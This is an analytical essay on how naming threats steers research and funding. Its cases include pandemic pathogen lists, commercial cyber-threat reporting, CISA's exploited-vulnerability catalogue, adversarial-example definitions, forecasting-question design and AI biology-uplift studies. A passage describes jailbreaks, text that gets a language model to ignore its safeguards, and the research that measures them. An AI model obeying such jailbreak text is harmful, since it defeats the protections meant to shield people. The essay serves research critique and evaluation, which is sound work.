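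The same year, Amesh Adalja and colleagues at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security argued in *The Characteristics of Pandemic Pathogens* that the field relied too heavily on lists of pathogens. Many of these lists, like those behind the biodefence spending after 2001, came from past outbreaks and old weapons programmes, and experts tended to treat them as settled. After consulting more than 120 specialists about the traits a germ would need to cause a global catastrophe, they concluded that the most likely candidate was an RNA virus that spreads through the air, can pass between people before they feel ill, and meets little existing immunity. Covid-19, which emerged 18 months later, fitted this description, although influenza fits most of it too.

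There is little evidence that these arguments led to much funding before the pandemic. Britain's health research institute spends more than £1 billion a year but had committed only about £3.8 million since 2009 to "hibernated" studies, which scientists plan in advance and activate when a new disease appears. The country had to build its much-admired survey of Covid-19 infections from scratch.

In 2022 NIAID gave $577 million to nine centres to develop antiviral drugs for coronaviruses and other families with pandemic potential. In 2024 it set up a vaccine network organised around virus families, with about $100 million a year. The WHO also reorganised its priorities by virus family that year. Covid-19 is the most likely reason for the timing, but the earlier proposals seem to have influenced what the money was for.

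In March 2025, US health officials cancelled the antiviral centres' grants, saying the Covid-19 pandemic was over. The centres had been working on several families of virus, but Congress had funded them with Covid-19 relief money.

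## What gets studied in cybersecurity when threats are named?

Cybersecurity specialists face real attacks every day, whereas pandemic planners may wait decades for a real test of their scenarios. Cybersecurity specialists also name threats often. Security firms name hacking groups, the US government publishes a list of software flaws that attackers are using, and researchers who try to fool image-recognition software have settled on a mathematical definition of an attack. The resulting reports, repair times and papers show which threats people worked on. It is harder to tell whether this work crowded out work on other threats or whether people would have neglected those anyway.

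### Named attackers

In October 2018 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, reported that spyware called Pegasus had infected the phone of Omar Abdulaziz, a Saudi dissident living in Canada. The next day, the journalist Jamal Khashoggi was murdered inside the Saudi consulate in Istanbul. Khashoggi and Abdulaziz had been using WhatsApp to plan an opposition campaign, and the spyware's operator, whom Citizen Lab linked to the Saudi government, could read their messages.

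Security firms rarely publish reports on threats to civil society, meaning groups such as activists, charities and journalists. Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay (2020), in *A tale of two cybers*, collected 700 public reports on targeted attacks from 2009 to 2018, 629 from commercial firms and 71 from independent research centres. Only 82 of the commercial reports, or 13%, discussed a threat to civil society. It was the main subject of 22, a secondary subject in 30 and a passing mention in the other 30. Just eight commercial reports tracked the use of commercial spyware like Pegasus against particular targets.

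Maschmeyer and colleagues propose a commercial explanation, that firms give these reports away to advertise the intelligence and protection they sell. Customers can't easily judge how good a security firm is, so a firm shows its skill by analyzing an impressive attack. Juan Andrés Guerrero-Saade, then a researcher at the security firm Kaspersky, called the aim a "PR-coup". Drawing on published statements and one interview with a researcher at another firm, Maschmeyer and colleagues concluded that firms are more likely to report on an attack if it involves a new technique, a prominent victim or a notorious attacker. Attacks on activists tend not to meet the first two criteria, because cheap methods often work against activists and activists can't afford premium protection.

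The countries named in the reports fit this account. Commercial firms attributed 35 of 40 attacks on civil society to China, Russia or Iran, the rivals that American customers worry about most. Independent centres attributed six attacks to those three countries and 11 to other governments, including those of Ethiopia, Mexico and Bahrain.

A share of 13% doesn't show under-reporting by itself, since nobody knows what share of all attacks hit civil society. Maschmeyer and colleagues therefore compared the commercial reports with the independent ones and with requests to a helpline run by the digital rights group Access Now. In Africa, commercial firms had reported three operations against civil society, all in Egypt, while independent centres had reported 12 in five countries. The helpline's cases were also more widely spread. But independent centres look for attacks on civil society, and people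 who call a helpline are a very different sample from a security firm's customers. Maschmeyer and colleagues accept both limits, and use the comparison only to show that firms could have reported more threats than they did. (Deibert directs Citizen Lab, so he had an interest in the answer.)

Their evidence about individual hacking groups is more convincing. APT28 is the security industry's name for a group that US prosecutors have tied to Russian military intelligence. Citizen Lab found that 21% of the targets in one APT28 campaign belonged to civil society and 24% to governments. SecureWorks, a commercial firm, put the civil society share of targets in another campaign at 36%. Yet only 15 of the 57 commercial reports on APT28 mentioned civil society, and two gave it priority.

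Some firms seem to have had information about attacks on activists and left it out of their reports. Five commercial reports covered Tropic Trooper, a group that attacked Tibetan activists as well as Asian governments and companies, but none mentioned activists. One cited Citizen Lab's earlier research on the group, and another listed a web address containing "tibetnews" in its technical details without comment. In a separate case, no firm reported on a hacker who spied on Tibetans with a budget of about $1,000 until the hacker's methods improved and the firm Recorded Future took an interest.

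Maschmeyer and colleagues don't claim to have proved why firms made these choices, and they describe the problem as omission, with no sign that anyone suppressed reports. They argue that the bias spreads because scholars and officials rely heavily on commercial reports. They think this helps explain why Russia's interference in the 2016 US election so surprised experts who had been expecting attacks on power grids. That is plausible, but they support it with examples and didn't measure how the reports affected anyone's research.

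### Named flaws

A software flaw is a more specific threat to name than a hacking group, and researchers can count the days until someone fixes it. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) began its Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue in November 2021. Tens of thousands of new flaws are found every year, and CISA cited research showing that attackers were using fewer than 4% of all known flaws. It told federal civilian agencies to fix the exploited flaws first and set a deadline for each, most often three weeks. Other organisations can use the catalogue voluntarily.

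Beardsley, who used to run the catalogue for CISA, gives four conditions for listing a flaw:

- It has a number in the standard public register of flaws.
- Users can do something about it, usually by installing an update.
- CISA has evidence, of its own or from trusted sources, that attackers have exploited it.
- It matters to US federal civilian interests, which CISA interprets broadly.

So the catalogue covers only what attackers have already done, whereas the cyber thresholds in AI companies' frameworks concern what a model could do. The condition about fixes can also exclude serious dangers. Attackers have exploited a Windows flaw known as BlackLotus, but in early 2026 it wasn't among the catalogue's 1,488 entries. Beardsley's explanation is that the flaw has no simple fix, and CISA could hardly order agencies to stop using Windows.

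A flaw left off the list can therefore still be dangerous. Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 9*, an analysis done with Cisco, found that the list omitted about 94% of the flaws with reliable evidence of exploitation. It also found that 38% of current exploitation attempts targeted flaws more than ten years old, many of them under-represented on the list.

Organisations fix flaws sooner when they are listed in CISA's Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue. *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog* (Edwards, 2024) used scans of more than a million organisations by the security company Bitsight. The median time to fix a flaw after Bitsight detected it was 174 days for listed flaws and 621 days for others. The Record's *Organizations patch CISA KEV list bugs 3.5 times faster than others* credited the catalogue with a "tangibly positive effect".

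The gap may have other causes, though. Nearly 60% of the listed flaws in Bitsight's sample were rated "critical", compared with 30% of the others, and organisations fix critical flaws faster anyway. When Edwards compared flaws of equal severity, organisations fixed listed ones 2.6 times as fast if they were critical and 1.8 times as fast if they were high. Listing made almost no difference for medium flaws. If listing alone made organisations hurry, the effect might be largest for medium flaws, because little else marks them as urgent. Perhaps organisations act on the list only when a flaw is also rated high or critical.

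Listed flaws differ from unlisted ones even when they are equally severe. Attackers are using them, so news reports and warnings from software makers may prompt repairs even without a CISA listing. A flaw must also have a workable fix to be listed, while some unlisted flaws may stay open because no fix exists. Bitsight could see only flaws exposed to the internet, about a fifth of the catalogue.

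The best evidence that the list changes behaviour comes from comparing federal agencies, which must obey it, with organisations that needn't. For critical flaws with a one-week deadline, federal agencies fixed 53.6% in time and other organisations fixed 34.2%. Across all deadlines, agencies were 63% more likely to finish on time. Both groups were dealing with listed flaws, so differences between listed and unlisted flaws can't explain this. However, federal agencies may be quicker at all repairs, and ruling that out would require data on how quickly they fix unlisted flaws.

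None of this shows whether unlisted flaws now wait longer because of the list. The 621 days was measured with the catalogue in place, and without it the figure might have been 500 or 700. The closest evidence comes from Cyentia, which reports that a typical organisation can fix about 15% of its flaws in a month, while new listings amount to about 1.5%. An organisation with 1,000 open flaws could fix 150, of which 15 would be new listings. Even if each of those took as much work as three ordinary repairs, it could still fix 105 others.

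That spare capacity may have shrunk since. The security company Tenable, summarising Verizon's 2026 report on data breaches, says that organisations had nearly 50% more listed flaws to fix in 2025 and fixed only 26% of them. VPN Central's *One billion KEV records show patching teams are working harder* describes a study of 10,000 organisations by another security company, Qualys, in which the share of critical flaws still open after a week rose from 56% to 63%, while the number of flaws handled grew to 6.5 times its 2022 level. Teams this stretched might well postpone repairs to unlisted flaws. But if they leave three-quarters of the listed flaws unfixed, many can't be putting the list first, which limits how much other work the list could displace.

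CISA adds more flaws to its list in some weeks than in others, so researchers could test whether urgent repairs crowd out ordinary ones. If they do, unlisted flaws should stay open longer after a busy week than after a quiet one in the same organisations.

The catalogue ranks flaws that somebody has already found. Shostack + Friends Blog's *Focus on high priority threats(?)* raises a concern about setting priorities while still looking for threats. People who do this may favour whatever comes to mind first, then stop looking when they have a few serious items or when the repair budget seems used up. The post recommends listing what could go wrong before deciding what to do about it. It also complains that much academic work on language model security has dealt with model theft, which matters most to the companies that own the models. The post doesn't count papers, but there is a long record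 from a field where researchers settled early on one kind of attack.

### A formal definition of the attacker

In 2013 researchers showed that they could make an image classifier mislabel a picture by changing it so slightly that people saw no difference. Over the next few years, hundreds of researchers came to define an attack by the limit ε on how far an altered picture may differ from the original. The most common version applies the limit to each colour value separately. For a picture x with correct label y, a classifier f and a change δ (delta), an attack succeeds if

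f(x + δ) ≠ y, with |δᵢ| ≤ ε for every colour value i in the picture.

Computers usually store each colour value as a number from 0 to 255. Researchers often set ε at 8/255 for small pictures and 4/255 for larger ones, so the attacker can change each value by at most 8 or 4 steps. A classifier's robust accuracy is the share of pictures it labels correctly whatever permitted change the attacker makes. Checking every permitted change is infeasible, so researchers attack the classifier and count the pictures it still labels correctly. If they fool it on 40 pictures out of 100, its robust accuracy is at most 60%, and a better attack might lower that limit.

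By 2020 there were more than 3,000 papers on such attacks and defences, according to Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*.

Some researchers doubted that this work had much to do with security. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) found that well over fifty papers on defences used these rules, but they could not find a real system whose attackers would need to make changes that nobody could notice. People who illegally stream a boxing match can crop the picture or film a television screen, because their viewers don't mind. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over. Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper, had helped to introduce the definition as a toy problem, hoping that solutions would carry over to harder ones.

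The definition is also a poor guide to what people notice. If an attacker shifts a picture one pixel to the side, hardly anyone will notice, but some pixel values where black meets white will change by up to 255, more than 30 times the usual limit of 8.

Gilmer and colleagues tested the best defence then available for handwritten digits, which nobody had broken under the standard rules. They altered only the background, leaving each digit easy to read, and the defence failed every time. They also drew a line across the picture at random, and typically needed only six attempts to cause an error. Several other defences made classifiers worse at labelling ordinary pictures, which helps an attacker who submits unaltered pictures until one is mislabelled.

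In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) looked at what attackers actually do. They searched a public database of AI incidents and found none that involved altered inputs of this kind or gradients, the signals that standard attacks use. A security company then gave them records from its phishing detector, which uses machine learning to spot fraudulent websites. In July 2022 the detector had given uncertain results for some 9,000 phishing pages. Most were unlike anything in its training data, and among the rest that the researchers examined, attackers were using tricks that had been around for decades.

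This evidence covers only pages the detector was unsure about, so it would not include an attack good enough to make the detector confidently wrong. Apruzzese and colleagues answered the question of whether real attackers compute gradients with "We cannot prove it (yet)".

A review of 1,549 papers at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021 found 88 about attacks on machine learning. Only three of the 88 gave any cost in dollars, and none counted the attacker's working time. Yet real attackers usually choose the cheapest method that works, so the money and time an attack takes would be among the first things a defender wanted to know.

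### What the definition was good for

The main defence of the definition is that it made results comparable. Without a shared test, anyone can claim that a system is hard to break. Croce and colleagues set up a public leaderboard, RobustBench, that tests every classifier with the same attacks and the same value of ε, so researchers can see what score a new method has to beat. In 2021 the best classifier for one set of small pictures labelled 92% of ordinary pictures correctly but had a robust accuracy of only 67%.

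To keep results comparable, the leaderboard's rules excluded some kinds of defence. Croce and colleagues left out classifiers that behave randomly, for example, because standard attacks give unreliable results against them. They acknowledged that this might bias the leaderboard, but preferred a narrower set of results that people could trust.

Carlini and colleagues gave another reason to study these attacks, unrelated to criminals. A classifier can beat people on ordinary pictures but do no better than random guessing on slightly altered ones, so robustness measures a kind of progress that ordinary tests miss. Even Gilmer and colleagues conceded that the volume of papers showed how much quantifiable rules help other researchers do follow-up work.

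Even this toy version of the problem remains largely unsolved after a decade, according to *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), which was presented at a leading machine-learning conference in 2026. Researchers have meanwhile turned to language models, for which they have no equivalent definition. A common topic is the jailbreak, a piece of text that gets a model to ignore its safeguards and produce something harmful. Taken literally, this description would count asking a model to repeat a harmful sentence as an attack. There is no natural limit on what the attacker may write and no formal test of "harmful", so researchers often ask another language model to judge.

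Rando and colleagues expect another decade of slow progress unless researchers return to smaller, well-defined problems. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues independently reached a similar view in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025). They suggest, for instance, testing separately for toxic language and copyright violations instead of combining them in one score.

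This is some of the best evidence for using precise threat models, because it comes from people who have worked both with and without one. It isn't conclusive, since language models are also harder to secure than image classifiers, and progress might have slowed under any definition. Precision also didn't guarantee good work in the earlier period. Schwinn and colleagues blame that period's slow progress largely on researchers who chased better scores without testing their defences properly. Many of those defences failed against attacks that already existed when the papers came out.

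Rando and colleagues also present the opposite view, that the field has moved on from toy problems to real ones. They think both kinds of research are worthwhile, as long as each paper is clear about which kind it is. Showing that someone can get dangerous instructions out of a chatbot is useful even without a formal definition of danger.

The old definition is still in use. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026) applies it to a new type of classifier, while *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on deep learning theory, warns that the definition is "not a complete theory of perceptual similarity". *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) reports that classifiers can meet the standard and still sort pictures into categories very differently from people. Its classifiers were all trained against the same kind of small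 change, so classifiers trained differently might do better.

### Did other threats lose out?

Security firms clearly select which threats to report, but there is little sign that their reports crowded out research on civil society. Firms had few paying customers among activists to begin with. Citizen Lab also preceded them with a 2009 study of Chinese spying on Tibetan exiles, and the firms then adopted its methods for their own purposes. Scholars are more likely to have changed direction, because free data on Russian and Chinese hackers makes those hackers easier to study. Comparing the topics of academic papers before and after the commercial reports became common could test this.

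CISA's catalogue probably changes people's behaviour more, at least where the law requires them to follow it. But it mostly changes the order of repairs, and a team that fixes a listed flaw this week can fix an unlisted one next week. The harm from postponing unlisted repairs would depend on how many attackers got in through those flaws during the delay.

Research on image classifiers is the most plausible case of crowding out. The people who wrote thousands of papers on tiny changes to pictures could have used their skills against spam, malware or phishing. Some of the harm is measurable, because some defences made classifiers worse at ordinary pictures. But Gilmer and colleagues surveyed papers rather than researchers' careers, and many of these researchers worked in machine learning and might otherwise have studied something unrelated to security. Research on spam and malware had also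 started earlier and continued alongside this work. When researchers did move on from the old definition, the field's focus shifted to language models rather than the mundane attacks critics had pointed to for years, so the definition can't have been the only thing keeping researchers from studying those attacks.

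## What is lost when a threat scenario must be settled yes or no?

Researchers who test image classifiers can change a poor definition of an attack and rerun the test, but forecasters have to choose a definition years before the event and keep it. Platforms such as Metaculus collect probabilities from thousands of people on questions like when AI will match human abilities, and score the forecasts once the answer is known. Before a forecast can be scored, someone has to turn a vague worry into a question that can be settled by observation, which is called operationalisation.

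### From a worry to a question

Metaculus gives "When will the United States collapse?" as an example of a poor question. It prefers to ask what score the country will get in the *Freedom in the World* report for 2050. That question has a source, a date and a number, so people who disagree about American politics can still agree on the answer. But it is also much narrower, since a coup would lower the score while a long economic decline might not.

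A question's resolution criteria are the written rules for settling it. Metaculus compares them to a legal contract, and they override anything in the question's background section. Administrators can resolve a yes-or-no question as Yes, No, or, if nobody can establish what happened, Ambiguous. They can also annul it if the facts are clear but the question didn't allow for them. Nobody gets a score for an ambiguous or annulled question.

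A common way to score forecasts is the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, with Yes counting as 1 and No as 0. Lower scores are better. If an event happens, a forecaster who gave it 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, and one who gave it 20% scores 0.64. This rewards honesty. Someone who believes an event has a 10% chance, and says so, can expect a score of

0.1 × (0.1 − 1)² + 0.9 × (0.1 − 0)² = 0.09,

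and any other answer would make the expected score worse.

Even careful writers fairly often produce questions that have to be annulled. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) put Metaculus's historical annulment rate at about 8%. They also built a system of AI agents that wrote 14,073 questions, mostly from news articles, and kept 1,499 after checking them. An expert forecaster who worked through 100 of these found three that needed annulling, all because the data weren't available. That suggests a rate of about 4%, but it could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 8%. The system's questions also ran for less than three months, which left little time for events to break their assumptions.

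To pass the checks, a question had to get the top rating for clarity, and an AI agent had to judge that another agent could "very certainly" settle it. This makes sense for a test of forecasting skill, but a question about a danger that nobody keeps records of would never pass. Most of the questions that passed are about government decisions, markets, diplomacy and court cases. The choice of news articles probably explains much of that, so we can't infer from the list of topics what the filters removed.

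### How questions go wrong

The simplest problem is an ambiguous term. One would-be forecaster saw only the title of a question about whether an AI song would reach the top 20 before 2027. They put the chance anywhere from 5% to 80%, depending on whether an AI had to write the song, sing it or just supply a few backing loops. The full criteria were a click away, but many people see only the title and the percentage.

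*Best practices for question writing*, part of a shared dictionary for AI forecasters, describes several less obvious ways a question can fail. The criteria may not cover every case. If the question is whether a journal article will find that software transcribes speech better than people, it is unclear how to count an article that finds software better in business meetings and worse everywhere else. A question can also resolve Yes for the wrong reason. If the question is whether a government will nationalise an AI lab, and the US government takes over Ford to rescue the car industry, the answer is arguably Yes because Ford has a self-driving research division.

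Other questions can be settled by something trivial. A forecast of when AI will beat people at the video game *Angry Birds* depends mostly on whether a capable team enters the yearly contest. The 2026 forum post *Hurtling through 2026* ran into a similar problem when checking a prediction that AI could make a game from a one-paragraph prompt. Two AI models rated the prediction as probably fulfilled, because some games on sale were advertised as made almost entirely by AI. The author suspected that people had done a lot more than write a paragraph, but thought AI could probably meet the strict criteria if someone set it up well. A safety researcher would usually care more about whether AI can do something than about whether anybody has done it.

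Forecasts can also depend too heavily on the exact threshold. A forecast of when AI could do 100% of jobs might be decades later than one for 99.999%, because of a few unusual occupations that have nothing to do with what people are worried about.

Forecasters can only receive a score on a question about human extinction if the answer is No, because nobody would survive a Yes. A forecaster who gives extinction a probability r then scores r², and lower scores are better. Someone who believes the chance is 10% gets 0.01 for saying so and a perfect 0 for saying extinction is impossible, so the best strategy is to enter the lowest probability the site accepts.

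Around mid-2026, Metaculus forecasters gave a 1% chance that humans would be extinct five years after artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrives, meaning AI with roughly human breadth of ability. They could have gone lower, since another forecast on the same page stood at 0.5%. But we can't tell how much of the 1% reflects what forecasters believe rather than how they are scored.

### What a 5% forecast means

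Suppose there is a 10% chance that AI will cause serious harm by 2035. Someone turns this worry into a question: "By the end of 2035, will a government inquiry find that an AI system helped to cause an attack that killed at least 1,000 people?" Say that these criteria cover routes carrying 40% of the risk. There is also a 1% chance of a spurious Yes, perhaps because an inquiry blames a chatbot that made no real difference. A perfect forecaster would then answer

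0.10 × 0.40 + 0.01 = 0.05, or 5%.

In 100 such worlds, the outcomes would be:

| | Question resolves Yes | Question resolves No | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious harm | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| No serious harm | 1 | 89 | 90 |
| Total | 5 | 95 | 100 |

A Yes would be fairly good evidence of serious harm, since such harm has happened in four out of five cases that get a Yes. A No is much less reassuring than it looks, because it lowers the chance that serious harm has happened only from 10% to about 6.3% (6 in 95).

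The forecast could also mislead a funder choosing between two research programmes. One would halve the risk from the routes in the question, which lowers the total risk from 10% to 8% and the forecast from 5% to 3%. The other would halve the risk from all other routes, which lowers the total risk to 7% but leaves the forecast at 5%. A funder who judged the programmes by their effect on the forecast would choose the first, even though the second reduces the total risk more.

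Broader criteria would help with this but would cause more false alarms. If they covered 80% of the risk and raised the chance of a false Yes to 5%, the forecast would be 13%, and only 8 in 13 Yes answers (62%) would be genuine.

A platform could publish an estimate of coverage beside each forecast so that readers could adjust for it. But the 40% in this example is invented, and a real estimate would be a guess about everything the criteria leave out, including routes nobody has thought of, and no one could score it. The forecast is more useful for tracking changes over time, because a rise from 5% to 10% would suggest that at least some of the covered routes had become more likely.

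### Metaculus's AGI questions

About 1,800 people on the forecasting site Metaculus have predicted when the first "weakly general" AI will arrive. To qualify, a single system must pass a Turing test, solve language puzzles, do well on the maths section of an American college entrance exam, and learn the 1984 Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* in under 100 hours of play. The blog post *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* noted that AI had met the first three criteria long before, leaving only the game. Yet as of mid-2026, the median forecast was September 2027. That date may depend less on how capable AI is than on when somebody tests a suitable system on the game.

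The criteria include a Turing test of the kind that would win a silver medal in the Loebner Prize, a chatbot contest. But a separate Metaculus question, *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI*, resolved as Ambiguous. If people disagree about whether a system qualifies as weakly general, the question's author and two AI experts whom the author picks decide by majority vote, according to the criteria reprinted by Our World in Data (2023).

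A second question is about AGI proper, and 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* calls its definition both too strict and too loose. The system must be good at robotics, so an AI that could do every office job but couldn't control a robot wouldn't count. But the definition doesn't test for long projects or new scientific ideas, so an AI could qualify and still be unable to do most remote work. The question therefore has both errors from the worked example, missed cases and spurious ones. Traders in a tiny play-money market, Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?*, put a 76% chance on the definition being too weak.

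The forecasts are still useful. The criteria stayed the same, so changes in the median date for AGI reflect changes in what forecasters expected rather than in what they meant by AGI. In 2020 the median was about 50 years away. By February 2026 it was 2033, and a few months later it was November 2030. Regular forecasters also know that they are predicting when the criteria will be met, but quoting the date to readers who have never seen the criteria can mislead them.

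Metaculus also has questions about life five years after AGI, most of which are answered with a number instead of a Yes or No. The median forecast for the share of Americans with jobs is 39.7%, compared with roughly 60% in recent years. Other questions cover inequality, extreme poverty and deaths from infectious disease. So a platform can include diffuse risks, and a number preserves more information than a Yes or No. But only 28 people had forecast employment and 29 inequality, while 168 had forecast extinction. Slow harms may interest people less, but forecasting a range of values also takes more effort than forecasting a single probability.

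### How many deaths count as a catastrophe?

In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran a tournament on existential risk with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, who have excellent records on shorter-term questions. FRI defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction as fewer than 5,000 people left alive. In a post written with FRI, Hadshar reports that the superforecasters' median estimate was a 2.13% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100 and a 0.38% chance of extinction from AI. AI experts put the chance of extinction at 3%.

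The five-year limit rules out slow disasters, however bad they are. With eight billion people alive, a catastrophe requires over 800 million deaths in five years. If AI caused 100 million extra deaths a year for 20 years, two billion people would die, but the disaster wouldn't count because no five-year period would include more than 500 million of those deaths.

For a later project on why people disagree about AI risk, FRI researchers wanted to define existential catastrophe to include a permanent dystopia and the loss of humanity's long-term potential, neither of which requires a death toll. They interviewed experts but struggled to write satisfactory resolution criteria for either, so they limited the definition to extinction and unrecoverable collapse. A question using that definition would resolve No if people lived comfortably but had permanently lost control to AI.

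The narrower definition did make the forecasts comparable. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, which describes the project, reports that participants who were worried about AI put the chance of existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, while sceptics put it at 0.12%. Both groups were answering the same question, so they disagreed about what AI will do. If each group had used its own definition of catastrophe, the gap might have come from the definitions instead.

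FRI's 2025 study of AI-enabled epidemics avoided the separate problem of proving AI's role. Experts estimated the yearly chance that people would cause, deliberately or by accident, an epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people. The median estimate was 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI models could match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test. AI appears only in the condition, so nobody has to decide whether a chatbot contributed to a particular outbreak. But the question excludes a natural outbreak that spread because health agencies had weakened, even if AI helped weaken them.

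How people are asked to answer can matter even more than the definition. When FRI surveyed the public about existential risk, the median answer was 5% in one version of the question and 1 in 15 million in another, which asked for odds and gave different examples of probabilities. This difference is far larger than any effect in the support theory experiments, although the public has less practice with tiny probabilities than superforecasters do.

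### The letter and the spirit

In 2006, users of a site called Tradesports bet on whether North Korea would launch a missile that left its airspace. North Korea launched one, but the contract accepted confirmation only from the US Department of Defense, which refused to discuss airspace, so Tradesports settled the bets as No.

Metaculus also follows the text where it can, mainly out of fairness. If two forecasters read the same criteria carefully but interpret them differently, one will get a bad score through no fault of their own, and their combined forecast will be worth less because it averages answers to two different questions. Strict rules also let strangers forecast together without trusting anyone's judgment.

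The alternative is for somebody to judge the question's intended meaning. The Manifold market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* was to resolve Yes if industry experts agreed that it had happened, so traders had to predict the experts' judgment as well as the technology. One trader who wanted to bet on the subject refused because they considered industry experts biased.

Strict rules seem better for near-term events that are easy to observe. The argument for a judge is stronger for a worry about 2050, since nobody writing today can foresee every way the criteria might go wrong. The same is usually true of diffuse risks. A panel could look at a decade of evidence and decide whether AI had seriously weakened public institutions, without having to identify a single event that did it. But it might also split along political lines, and the forecast would then depend mostly on who was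 on the panel.

### Attempts to write better questions

Forecasters have tried to combine the two approaches. The team behind the shared dictionary also set up a council of AI researchers to settle questions that need judgment, and published 76 AI questions with detailed criteria. One asked whether a neural network would score at least 70% on a high-school maths exam by 2021. It could resolve Yes if someone reported that score on a particular test, if the council was 95% sure that a competent lab could have achieved it, or if a model did something equally impressive on another test. The second option keeps the question from resolving No merely because nobody tried.

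Metaculus also has Resolution Councils, but because expert time is scarce, it uses them only for questions it thinks could be among the most important 1%. Forecasters' attention is scarce too, so Metaculus approves only as many questions as it thinks they can properly consider. This means a question about one danger can displace a question about another on the platform.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, describe the basic difficulty as a trade-off between rigour and relevance. The questions that matter most may take decades to settle, and quicker ones may not matter. They propose linking the two with conditional trees, in which forecasters take a question that can be settled soon and estimate how likely a later outcome is if the answer is Yes and if it is No.

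To compare questions, they use an Evidence Ratio. For a later outcome X and an early event A, it is roughly

|average P(X if A) − average P(X if not A)| ÷ typical disagreement among forecasters,

where "disagreement" is the standard deviation of their answers, averaged over the two cases. In one of their illustrations, the chance of explosive economic growth by 2045 is 45% if AI becomes strong at software engineering by 2030 and 10% if it doesn't. If forecasters' answers typically differ by 10 points in each case, the ratio is 35 ÷ 10 = 3.5. A question about whether the Red Sox will win the World Series gets 0, because the chance of explosive growth is 15% either way.

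FRI tested the idea by interviewing 21 AI experts and three superforecasters to produce 75 questions, then asking eight superforecasters how much each answer would change their view of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. The average question due to resolve in 2030 was nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms.

That is a large improvement, but it comes from eight people's opinions about how their own minds would change. The improvement also depends on the final outcome being extinction. A good question about slow institutional decline would score badly if forecasters saw no connection between decline and extinction, and an unknown way of failing can't score at all, because nobody has written a question about it.

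For outcomes that are too distant or too final to score, Karger and colleagues suggest reciprocal scoring, in which two teams of skilled forecasters each predict the other's median answer. The teams get their scores within days, even for forecasts about extinction. FRI used this method in its 2022 tournament. Karger and colleagues accept that two teams may agree because they share a misconception. For example, if neither team has thought of a danger, both could score well despite ignoring it.

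### Do forecasts change what anyone studies?

No funder or AI laboratory seems to have published an account of starting, stopping or redirecting safety research because of one of these forecasts. Some funders do pay for forecasting research, as Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, did for Bosse and colleagues. This shows that they are interested in forecasts, but not that forecasts influence their other grants. Karger and colleagues treated the effect on policymakers as a hypothesis, and proposed testing it by randomly assigning policymakers to see forecasts from better or worse sets of questions. A similar trial with grant-makers would be cheap, and could also compare narrowly worded questions with broad ones.

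The nearest evidence comes from the 2022 tournament, where FRI asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among different existential risks. The superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 was almost twice as likely as an AI catastrophe (4% against 2.13%), but they gave AI the largest share of both. At the end of the tournament, FRI asked them to divide $50 billion in a world where nobody yet spent anything on catastrophic risks, and this time they put nuclear weapons first. Hadshar suggests that they may have seen AI as underfunded at the time. The money was imaginary, but real funders who think the same way would consider how much others already spend on a danger as well as how likely forecasters say it is.

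## Has AI safety research followed the named scenarios?

There is little record of forecasts changing what researchers study, but the influence of scenarios in safety frameworks is easier to trace. The clearest example is the novice who uses a chatbot to make a biological weapon. Several AI companies included a version of this scenario in their frameworks, and by early 2026 researchers had tested the idea with quiz questions, long computer exercises and an eight-week laboratory trial.

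The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* describes the tests companies build from such a scenario. The cheapest kind compares a new model's scores on biology questions with those of an older model the company already considers safe. If the new model does much better, the company can test whether the new model removes a "bottleneck", such as a missing skill that stops people from doing harm. The most expensive kind simulates a large part of the scenario, for example in a human uplift study where only some of the novices can use the model.

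Choosing a bottleneck requires having some attacker in mind. The Forum's example is laboratory skill, which a novice lacks. A team of trained virologists already has that skill and might lack money or a workable idea instead, so a test of laboratory skill would be a poor measure of how much a model helps them.

### Novices at a computer

In early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in the experts' own specialties. Until then, companies could cite poor scores on biology benchmarks as evidence that a model wasn't dangerous. A co-author of the laboratory trial, writing for METR (2026), explained that companies could no longer make this argument once models beat experts on most of the benchmarks. But a high score didn't show that an untrained person could put the model's knowledge to use.

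Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices difficult biology problems and up to 13 hours for the longest ones. Ten people without a science background alternated between using several AI models and using only the internet. Another 47, who had science or engineering backgrounds and could program, typically did one task each, with or without AI. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks with expert scores, although the experts had no AI and only 15 to 30 minutes per question.

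The models often did better alone than when novices used them. Some participants evidently failed to get good answers from the models, or didn't recognise the good answers they got. A study of "a novice with a chatbot" therefore measures how well people use chatbots as well as how capable the chatbot is, and people may get better at using chatbots even if the model stays the same.

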